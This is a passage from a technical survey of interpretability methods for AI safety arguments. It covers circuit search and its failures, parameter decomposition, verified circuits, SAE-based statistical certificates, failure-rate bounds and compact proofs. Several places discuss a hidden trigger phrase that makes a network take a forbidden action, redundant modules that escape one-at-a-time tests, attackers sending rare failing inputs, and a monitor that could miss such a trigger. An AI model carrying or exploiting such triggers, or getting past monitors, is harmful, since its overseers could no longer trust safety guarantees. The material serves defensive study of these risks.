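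In another experiment, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. On such prompts, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. The network was right on 81% of the prompts with two names of the same gender, so it was not relying on the second rule. Of 100 searches from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun on same-gender prompts, where the network usually chose it.

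Drori mostly used zero ablation, after finding that it gave smaller circuits, and suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. But mean ablation is open to the same kind of selection, because it also fixes each omitted node at a constant. The results are evidence against the search for circuits, not against training with few weights.

A circuit that passes on one task may also describe its components' functions only for that task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that components can function differently on different inputs and tests whether single weights have an understandable role across the whole training distribution.

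Sparse training needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense training to reach the same ability, so it is not a direct way to explain the most capable models. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception, with learned maps between their activations, and using the sparse model in safety cases. In two preliminary experiments, changing one node of the sparse model and mapping that change onto the dense model moved the dense model's answer in the expected direction. Any mismatch between the two models would add to the unexplained remainder.

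### Effects that single removals miss

In a reply to Drori, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition explains why fixed ablations can mislead. When many nodes are omitted, some have effects that cancel. A search can produce almost any output from very few nodes by choosing which of these to keep. The remedy is to ablate random or deliberately damaging subsets of the omitted nodes instead of all of them.

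Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the problem with a small logical network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines six components by XOR, written ⊕. The XOR of two values is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so two equal values always cancel:

output = v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The second and third components cancel, as do the fourth and fifth, so the output is x₂. The circuit made of v₁, v₂ and v₃ also computes x₂. Removing either v₂ or v₃ alone makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, so both look essential when tested one at a time. But removing them together leaves v₁, which computes x₂ by itself.

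The circuit made of v₂ and v₄ also computes x₂, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. It shares no component with the circuit made of v₁ alone. Both reproduce the network's output perfectly, so this test cannot establish which one is the network's mechanism. Hadad and colleagues construct ordinary neural networks with the same property, using pairs of neurons that cancel each other.

Redundancy causes the opposite error, which is more dangerous for a safety argument. Suppose a network takes a forbidden action if either of two modules detects a trigger phrase. Removing one module changes nothing, because the other still causes the action. A researcher who tests them one at a time could therefore mistake both for harmless and leave them in the remainder.

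Testing all pairs would reveal both errors in these examples, but components in larger groups can also cancel or replace each other. A network with 72 components has 2,556 pairs and about 5 × 10²¹ subsets, so researchers have to sample the subsets, search for damaging ones, or prove something about all of them.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, relies on sampling and searching. It splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, whereas an SAE splits activations and leaves an error. The parts should also be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. Removing the corresponding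 part of the weights should not change the output on inputs unrelated to the fact.

Braun and colleagues point out that requiring the parts to sum to the network's weights is stricter than requiring them to reproduce its behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Their first method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. However, each part took as much memory as the whole network. For each input, the method also kept the parts with the highest estimated importance and removed the rest together, so the effects of the removed parts could cancel each other out.

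Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems, again in toy models. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction v in the incoming activations and writes along one direction u. For every input, a small trained network predicts the importance g of each term, from 0 to 1. The training procedure then multiplies each term by a random factor between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A term with g = 1 stays intact, while a term with g = 0 may be multiplied by any factor from 0 to 1. A second penalty keeps the values of g low, so a term receives a high g only if weakening it would change the output.

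Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They add the part of each matrix that the terms fail to reproduce:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …)

The sum is exact when it includes Δ, which plays the same role for weights as the reconstruction error e does for activations. The method always assigns Δ an importance of 0, so Δ must be removable on every input. The method also covers attention layers, whereas attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

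Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices into 38,912 terms, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. At a typical token, 205 of them had an importance above zero. The following results are without Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training computation after which the model itself had reached the same loss:

| Terms used | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
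| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All terms | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random partial removal | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only terms with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only terms with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Running only the terms with g above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, which typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 21%. Random partial removal does less damage because on average it leaves half of each unimportant term in place. It can reveal cancellation but is otherwise a milder test than complete removal.

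In the adversarial version, an optimiser adjusts the factors step by step to make the output as different as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the difference by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions:

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

By a standard inequality, if the divergence between two predictions is D, the probabilities they give any event differ by at most √(D/2). At 20 steps this limit is 64 percentage points, and from 80 steps it exceeds 100, so it gives no information. To guarantee the tolerance of 0.9 percentage points in the first section's example, D would have to be at most 0.00016. These divergences are only the largest found in each search, and they increased greatly with longer searches, so even the figure for 320 steps may be below the true maximum.

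The real network always runs with every term at full strength, so the damaging combinations the optimiser found never occur in use. An unrestricted search could also break a correct description by exploiting random noise, so Bushnaq and colleagues required the same choice of factors for a whole batch of text. They do not think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. Their results still show that the terms they label unimportant are active, and that the model's output depends on the balance among them.

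### Checking every value with a verifier

A proof covers the worst case even when a search would miss it. Hadad and colleagues obtain such proofs for small image networks using a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. They define two properties of a circuit using a continuous region of inputs, Z, and a tolerated change in the output, δ. For example, Z could contain all images whose pixels each differ by at most a small amount from those of a few test images.

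A circuit is input-robust if replacing the remainder with a fixed value α, such as zero, is safe on every input in the region:

|f(c(z), α) − f(c(z), R(z))| ≤ δ for every z in Z

It is patching-robust if, for a given test image x, the remainder may take any value that it has anywhere in the region:

|f(c(x), R(z)) − f(c(x), R(x))| ≤ δ for every z in Z

Input robustness directly bounds the difference between the network and the circuit run in its place. Patching robustness extends resampling from a random selection of values to every value in a continuous range.

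Checking these properties requires comparing two networks, but verifiers normally handle one, so Hadad and colleagues combine the original and a copy reduced to the circuit into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier must prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit receives x, the original receives z, and the original's activations outside the circuit feed into the circuit's half.

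To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and consider its components one at a time. They remove a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still has the required property. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a check on the test images alone, and then used the verifier to see how often the resulting circuits were input-robust:

| Images | Components in the network | Circuit from samples | Share of these that are robust | Verified circuit | Time to verify |
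|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The circuits based on samples took less than a second each to find, but most of them failed on some input within a small region around the images they had passed on. Adding one to three components on average was enough to make them provably robust. So a few components account for much of what zero ablation on samples misses in these networks.

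The results for patching robustness were similar. Depending on the data set, 38 to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation were robust, compared with 33 to 63% of those found with mean ablation. The verified circuits were of similar size and took 3 to 90 minutes to produce. On CIFAR-10, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 components, so the certificate covers a remainder of only six or seven components.

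For the three classification tasks, the certificates cover only the score of the correct class, so another class's score could still rise and overtake it. A safety argument would need to limit the error in the scores of all actions, including the forbidden one. If every score in the description is within δ of the network's, the probability of any action differs by a factor of at most e^(2δ). With δ = 0.1, if the description gives the forbidden action a probability of 0.1%, the network is guaranteed to give it at most about 0.12%.

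The networks are also tiny by current standards (the one for MNIST has 10,479 parameters), and each certificate covers the neighbourhoods of three images. Exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with their size. Hadad and colleagues limited the main search in each query to 45 seconds, and between 1 and 5% of the robustness checks on the circuits from samples ended without an answer. They expect their method to extend to larger networks as verifiers improve.

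Under certain conditions, requiring both properties together also solves the problem of joint effects. With zero ablation, adding a component to a correct circuit can break it, as adding v₂ to v₁ does in the XOR example. Suppose instead that the circuit must work for every input in one region and every value of the remainder from a region at least as large. Moving a component from the remainder into the circuit then only restricts that component to its true values, so it cannot make the circuit worse. Removing components one at a time until no single one can be removed therefore leaves a circuit from which no group can be removed either. The proof requires any mixture of component values from different inputs to count as a possible value of the remainder, which may not hold in a real network.

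Under the same conditions, one can also prove a lower limit on the size of any correct circuit. If removing a group of components breaks the full network, every correct circuit must contain at least one member of that group. A correct circuit must therefore be at least as large as the smallest set with a member from every known group. Hadad and colleagues computed this limit for the MNIST network from groups of up to three components. In some cases the circuit they had found was that size, which proves that no smaller circuit is correct.

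### Stability when the examples change

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "certified" for a different guarantee. It addresses the risk that a circuit may depend on the particular examples used to find it. For instance, a circuit for recognising crocodiles should not change much if a few of the photographs are replaced.

Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits. It creates many smaller data sets by deleting each example with a fixed probability p, runs the procedure on each, and counts how often every component appears in the result. A component is certified as part of the circuit if its share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ, and certified as outside it if the share of votes against it exceeds τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out. With a chosen level of confidence, the certified decisions stay the same after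 any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the data set, where r is the largest whole number with

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

For example, if p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, the chance that a smaller data set contains none of five edited examples is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The edits make no difference in those cases, so they can affect at most 41% of the votes. A component with more than 95% of the votes keeps at least 54%, still a majority. With six edits the guaranteed share falls below half, so r is 5.

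Anani and colleagues tested the method on image networks and on GPT-2. On images that differed from the original data, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than circuits found in the ordinary way, and used up to 41% fewer neurons. On language tasks, they were at least as accurate as ordinary circuits and used up to 80% fewer connections. In the crocodile example, the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and abstained on one that responds to birds.

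The certificate places no limit on how much the circuit's output can differ from the network's. A procedure that returned an empty circuit for every data set would be stable but explain nothing. Stability is still useful evidence in a safety argument, because it shows that the choice of components to examine did not depend on a few chosen examples. However, Drori found that the same prompts led to different circuits depending on the random start of the search, and stability does not rule out this kind of variation.

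## Statistical certificates from held-out data

The verifier proofs in the previous section hold for every input in a region, but so far only for tiny networks. A statistical certificate can cover a language model with billions of parameters, because computing it only requires running the model on a sample of texts. Its guarantee is weaker because it bounds only an average over texts from the same source and has a small, stated probability of being wrong.

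Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a certificate of this kind from an SAE. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, measure how the model performs on held-out data (texts not used to set up the test), and use the measurements to bound the original model's average loss.

### From a sample average to a guarantee

Suppose we measure a model's loss on N texts drawn independently from some source. By chance, the average over the sample may be lower than the true average over the source. If every loss lies in an interval of width Δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by more than t:

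probability ≤ exp(−2Nt²/Δ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that fails with probability at most δ:

true average ≤ sample average + Δ·√(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so it works equally well for small and large models, provided nobody adjusts the model after seeing the sample. The margin on the right halves when the sample size quadruples.

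The usual loss has no upper limit, because −log₂ p grows indefinitely as p approaches zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix each prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

p̃ = ½·p + ½·(1/V)

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure loss in bits, so each additional bit means the model gave the correct token half the probability. For Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the smoothed loss always lies between 1 and 18 bits, and Δ is 16.97. A model that guesses uniformly also has a loss of 16.97 bits, and they call a certificate vacuous if it is no lower than that.

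### The certificate step by step

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep the model and the SAE fixed. They run the SAE on calibration data of 2.24 million tokens of English web text and record every feature that ranks among the 64 strongest on at least one token. These features form the pool, which at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B contains 130,700 of the SAE's 131,072 features.

Next they build a proxy, h. It runs the model up to the chosen layer, encodes the activation, discards all features outside the pool, keeps the 64 strongest of the others, decodes them, and lets the model's own later layers finish the computation. On N new texts of 32 tokens each, they measure three quantities:

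- R̂(h), the proxy risk, is the proxy's average loss.
- ε̂, the loss gap, is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and its loss with the unrestricted SAE in place.
- η̂, the support mismatch, is the share of texts on which the unrestricted SAE uses a feature outside the pool.

Let R(M) be the original model's true average loss. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

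R(M) ≤ R̂(h) + ε̂ + Δ·η̂ + 2Δ·√(ln(3/δ)/(2N)) + Δ·√(ln(6/δ)/(2N))

The first three terms come from two comparisons. Inserting the SAE changes the average loss by at most the loss gap. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing on a text whose features all belong to the pool, and changes the loss by at most Δ on any other text. The last two terms are Hoeffding margins for the three measurements. Each margin is allowed to fail with probability δ/3, which is why the logarithm contains a 3. The 6 is there because the margin for the loss gap covers errors in both directions.

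With 10,000 texts and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the terms for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B are:

| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Proxy risk | 6.206 |
| Loss gap | 0.915 |
| Mismatch, 16.97 × 0.0029 | 0.049 |
| Sampling margins for proxy risk and mismatch | 0.486 |
| Sampling margin for the loss gap | 0.263 |
| Certificate | 7.919 |

The first three terms add up to about 7.17 bits, a floor that more evaluation texts cannot lower. The model's measured loss is 5.29 bits, equivalent to a typical probability of 1 in 39 for the correct token. The certificate of 7.92 bits corresponds to 1 in 242, and uniform guessing to 1 in 128,000.

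It is easy to do better than uniform guessing. If the three measured terms stayed the same, about 60 texts would be enough to bring the certificate for layer 30 below 16.97 bits.

### Why the early layers fail

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal repeated the measurement at eight layers of Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the share of tokens for which the model's most probable next token stayed the same when they inserted the SAE:

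| Layer | Proxy risk | Loss gap | Mismatch | Floor | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 49.6% |
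| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 67.0% |

For layers 4 to 16, the floor is above 16.97 bits, so the certificate is vacuous however many texts one evaluates. This is mainly because the certificate counts the reconstruction error twice. The proxy's loss is already close to the model's own loss plus the loss gap, and the theorem adds the gap again. The floor is therefore roughly 5.29 + 2ε̂ + 16.97·η̂. Even with no mismatch, the floor falls below 16.97 bits only if the gap is less than 5.84 bits, and the gaps at layers 4, 8 and 12 are larger.

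Layer 16 narrowly misses certification. Its proxy risk and loss gap add up to 16.17 bits, and only the mismatch term raises the floor above the limit. Reducing the mismatch from 5.2% to below 4.7% would be enough to certify the layer. More calibration data might do this, since at layer 30 an eightfold increase reduced the mismatch from 24.7% to 0.3% and the certificate from 12.05 to 7.92 bits.

The mismatch term also greatly overstates the harm from a missing feature. In another test at layer 30, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed from the pool every feature occurring fewer than 50 times in the calibration data. The mismatch rose to 88.5% and the certificate to 22.89 bits, but the proxy's loss increased by only about 0.0001 bits. One could avoid the term by directly measuring the loss gap between the model and the restricted proxy.

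The SAE settings may also have contributed to the poor results at early layers. The Llama SAE was designed for 192 active features per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran it with 64 to match the other models. At layer 30, they tested the effect of the number of active features using a stricter certificate, which has to hold for every possible pool of the same size at once. This certificate needed about 61,000 texts to beat uniform guessing with 32 active features, but about 1,000 with 128.

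The massive activations introduced in the section on measuring undescribed computation may also be a factor. Delisle and Tan note that in Llama these activations are concentrated at the first token of a text. A poor copy of that token could disturb attention in all later layers, but nobody has tested whether this happened here.

### Local error and amplification

A large loss gap at an early layer can arise because the SAE copies that layer badly or because the many later layers amplify a small error. To separate the two causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal sent the original activation and the SAE's copy through the next h layers and computed the KL divergence between the two resulting probability distributions. For h = 0 or 1, the divergence mostly reflects the quality of the copy. Its growth with h reflects amplification, the factor g in the recursion from the second section.

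At layers 4 and 8, the copies were already noticeably wrong, and the divergence grew sharply within one or two layers and exceeded 11 bits at the output. At layers 12, 16 and 20, the divergence started lower but built up over more layers. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it started low and hardly grew. The late layers' shorter path to the output doesn't fully explain their advantage, since they also did better over the same number of steps. But the flat curve for layer 30 is weak evidence of low amplification, because only one layer comes after layer 30.

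GPT-2 Small did not show this pattern. Its certificates were similar across layers 0 to 10. At layer 6, the certificate with 10,000 texts was 8.28 bits, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that the effect of depth depends on the model and SAE.

Other measurements of amplification agree with parts of the Llama result. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small disturbance in a language model grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Its size at each layer was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, which supports treating amplification as a constant factor for small errors. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues found that transcoders could replace the MLPs in the last layers of an image model with little loss of accuracy,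 but that errors compounded when they replaced long runs of layers.

The number of layers alone does not determine the amplification. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, added random noise to the weights and inputs of every linear layer inside the transformer blocks of nine language models. If η is the size of the noise relative to the values it disturbs, the total amplification for small η is

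G = √(2 · average KL divergence) / η

G fell from 7.3 in the 12-layer GPT-2 to 3.4 in the 48-layer GPT-2. In three 24-layer models, G was 5.5 (GPT-2 medium), 7.5 (Pythia-1.4B) and 29.7 (Pythia-410M). The inequality from the previous section implies that noise of size η changes the probability of any event by at most G·η/2 on average. For 1% noise, this bound is 3.6 percentage points in the 12-layer GPT-2 and 15 percentage points in Pythia-410M.

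Tarawneh also found that, in networks trained from scratch, dividing each layer's contribution to the residual stream by the square root of the number of layers prevents amplification from growing with depth. A developer could therefore design a network to make later error bounds easier to obtain.

These values of G were measured with random noise, so they may be too low for SAE errors, for the reasons given in the section on undescribed computation. Random errors that resemble real activations are also an uncertain substitute. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), how closely their effect matched that of SAE errors varied considerably between layers. Anyone making a safety argument should therefore measure amplification with the errors of the description they use.

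### What the detour through the SAE adds

Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to Llama-3-8B on the same 10,000 texts is simpler and gives a better certificate of 5.29 + 0.21 = 5.50 bits, compared with 7.92 bits through the SAE.

The certificate through the SAE is never lower than the direct bound. The comparisons that prove the theorem also show that the model's average loss on any sample is at most R̂(h) + ε̂ + Δ·η̂. The direct bound adds one sampling margin to that loss, and this margin is smaller than the margins in the SAE certificate. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is tighter, as they did for an earlier version of their method in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026). They want to know whether the SAE preserves enough of the model's predictions to support any certificate.

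For a safety argument, the certificate adds no assurance about the model's loss, but the loss gap it includes is useful evidence about the remainder. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the gap alone gives a bound of 0.915 + 0.208, or about 1.12 bits. So, with 95% confidence, replacing layer 30 with the SAE's reconstruction changes a text's loss by at most 1.12 bits on average. This bounds the remainder's effect at that layer without assuming anything about what the reconstruction error contains.

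A loss gap still doesn't tightly bound behaviour. Even at layer 30, inserting the SAE changed the model's most probable token a third of the time. The average KL divergence between the predictions with and without the SAE was 1.11 bits. This only guarantees that the probability of an event differs by at most 62 percentage points on average, while the example in the first section could tolerate a difference of at most 0.9 points.

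A proxy with a lower loss can still perform worse on a task. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the original model answered 70.5% of the questions correctly. The proxy at layer 24 reached 64.6% and the one at layer 30 reached 61.9%, although layer 30 has the better certificate. The layer 30 proxy did better than the layer 24 proxy on two other tests, PIQA and HellaSwag.

The loss gap also does not capture some changes within each text. At layer 30, the log-probability of the correct token changed by 1.40 bits on average, ignoring the sign. The gap is only 0.92 bits, partly because smoothing reduces large changes and partly because increases and decreases within a text can cancel before the certificate takes the absolute value.

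A good certificate, like a high replacement score, is no evidence that anyone understands the features. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal randomly swapped the SAE's features but kept their strengths, the loss gap rose substantially in all three models. The learned features therefore matter for the reconstruction, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that a dictionary with no human meaning could pass the same test.

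The 95% confidence applies to one layer that the researchers choose in advance. If they test eight layers and report the best, they should divide δ by eight. This raises the certificate for layer 30 by only about 0.16 bits, to 8.08. The certificate also covers replacing only one layer, whereas a description of a whole computation usually replaces many.

### Averages and rare behaviour

If a network behaves dangerously on one text in a million, those texts can change the average loss by at most 0.000017 bits, because the smoothed loss of a text can vary by at most 16.97 bits. The sampling margins at layer 30 add up to 0.75 bits, about 44,000 times as much. Reducing even the direct bound's margin to 0.000017 bits would take about 1.5 trillion texts.

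Dangerous texts may not increase the loss, because loss measures how well a model predicts existing text. A model could predict every sentence of a web page accurately and still take a forbidden action when a user asks it to continue from a certain phrase.

FVU has the same weakness. Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on ordinary texts but all of it on one text in a million, and that text is the one that matters. If the activations on that text vary about as much as usual, FVU rises from 20% to 20.00008%, a change too small for anyone to notice.

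Counting failures gives a more useful limit. A network that fails at rate p passes all of n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

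For 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 1.2% for the same data, because it doesn't account for how little outcomes vary when failures are rare. Even 0.03% may be too high, since a billion uses at that rate would produce 300,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

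Drug-safety researchers apply this rule to side effects that were not observed in a trial. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, observing zero events does not rule out that the treatment causes the effect, and it also matters how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Thoroughness matters for a monitor that checks a network's outputs too. If the monitor detects only half of all failures, the limit on the failure rate after 10,000 trials with no detected failures is 6 in 10,000.

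The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages. If only 100 of the 10,000 trials are in Finnish, the limit for Finnish is 3%. The overall limit can therefore be low even when there is very little evidence about a particular kind of use.

One can apply the rule to the remainder by counting the texts on which the description and the network disagree about a forbidden action. If they never disagree in 10,000 texts, the rule limits the rate of disagreement to 0.03%. However, if the network takes no forbidden action on the same texts, the rule gives the same limit on the rate of forbidden actions without any description. A description is more valuable if it supports conclusions about unsampled inputs, but the statistical guarantee does not cover them.

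### When the inputs change

Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three both assume that the test texts come from the same source as the texts the network will process in use. The certificate for Llama-3-8B covers 32-token passages of English web text, which are very different from the inputs of an assistant that reads long conversations and writes code.

Even a modest change in the inputs can make a guarantee much weaker. Suppose 10,000 trials give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, but 5% of inputs later come from a new source. The old bound still applies to the other 95%, but the network might fail on every new input, so the overall bound rises to about 5%. A bound on the average loss could rise by up to 0.05 × 16.97 = 0.85 bits.

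An attacker can cause a much larger change. If one text in a million makes the network fail, an attacker who finds it can send only that text, and the failure rate becomes 100%. The guarantee still holds for the original source but does not cover the attacker's inputs.

A weaker guarantee still holds if one can limit how much more common any input becomes in use. If no input is more than 100 times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate can be at most 100 times as high, so 0.03% becomes 3%. Such a limit might be defensible for a network that processes standard forms, but it is hard to justify for a public chatbot, where anyone can send the same unusual message thousands of times.

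Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested their certificate on corrupted text while keeping the original feature pools. When they replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, the certificates stayed below the loss of uniform guessing. On sequences of entirely random tokens, the certificates became vacuous. In both cases, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal remeasured the proxy risk, loss gap and mismatch on the corrupted text, so the experiment tests whether a new sample can yield a new certificate and provides no evidence that the old one remains valid.

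Their earlier paper suggests a way to detect some changes during use. The number of active SAE features rose sharply on random noise, so a monitor could count active features and flag inputs that look unlike the certified source. But random noise is an easy case, and a trigger phrase inside an ordinary sentence might activate a normal number of features.

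## Worst-case proofs and average-case estimates

The statistical certificates in the previous section hold only for inputs that resemble the test sample. A proof about a network's weights can cover every possible input, including those an attacker chooses. The verified circuits described earlier have proofs, but these cover only small regions around a few images. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were the first to use an explanation of a network's mechanism to shorten a proof about all of its inputs. They also found that such proofs are hard to extend to larger networks, because a proof has to assume the worst about every part the explanation leaves out, and with many such parts these assumptions can make the bound vacuous. The main alternative is to estimate the likely combined effect of the unexplained parts,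 which gives up certainty.

### A transformer that picks the largest of four numbers

The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so Gross and colleagues could compare every proved bound with the true accuracy. They used a transformer with a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights, and trained 151 copies from different random starts. Each copy was trained on less than 2.5% of the inputs, yet the average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

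All the copies work in much the same way. The head computes an attention score for each of the four input numbers by comparing it with the last one. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so each increase of 1 multiplies it by about 3.4. On the input 12, 40, 36, 7, the number 40 gets about 140 times as much attention as 36. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their attention, so 40 gets the highest output score.

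This explanation leaves a remainder. The order of the numbers slightly affects both attention and copying. The last number also influences the output directly through the residual stream, without passing through the head. The head copies numbers below about 7 unreliably. When Gross and colleagues deleted the effect of order on attention, accuracy was 99.93%, so that effect hardly matters. But they learned this by running the network, and nobody can run a large network on every possible input.

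A short proof has to allow for the remainder without measuring it on each input, so it assumes the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained mechanism puts the right answer 13 points ahead of its nearest rival, and the unexplained parts can add at most 5 points to the rival. The right answer still leads by at least 8 points, so the proof counts the input as correct. If the unexplained parts could add 15 points, the proof would have to count the input as wrong, even if they add that much only on very different inputs. The proved accuracy can therefore be far below the true accuracy but never above it.

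Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, which people prove once for all networks with this architecture, that a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a number above that network's accuracy. The second is the result of running that calculation on one trained network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

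### Shorter proofs give weaker bounds

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This brute-force calculation gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. For any wrong answer, a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more damage than the worst of them would if it replaced all the others. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To certify the input 12, 40, 36, 7, the proof checks combinations of 40, 7 and 12, and combinations of 40, 7 and 36. If the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. The proof also assumes the most damaging order of the numbers. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the computation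 it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average across the 151 copies and takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly a four-millionth of the number required by brute force.

Gross and colleagues devised 100 further strategies whose operation count grows more slowly than cubically. These strategies group all numbers well below the largest and assume that each receives as much attention and harms the output as much as any of them could. The best one guarantees at least 70.2% accuracy in about 2²¹ operations.

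Much of the loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10, so the two always cancel. If a proof bounds each part separately, the worst case is that the first adds 0 and the second subtracts 10, a loss of 10 points that never happens. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the best sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

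| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Attention errors bounded factor by factor | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, which is how many numbers are still needed to specify the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. A brute-force proof uses no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof leaves little more than three tables of 64 × 64 numbers, for attention, copying and the direct path. In the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability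 as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure the compression.

The number of unexplained dimensions does not determine how good the bound is. With the same 2¹³ unexplained dimensions, the proved accuracy is 70.2% or 34.9%, depending on how the proof combines the worst cases. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be higher for copies of the network that the explanation fitted better. But across different kinds of proof, shorter proofs use more understanding of the network and give worse bounds, because each simplification discards something the network computes.

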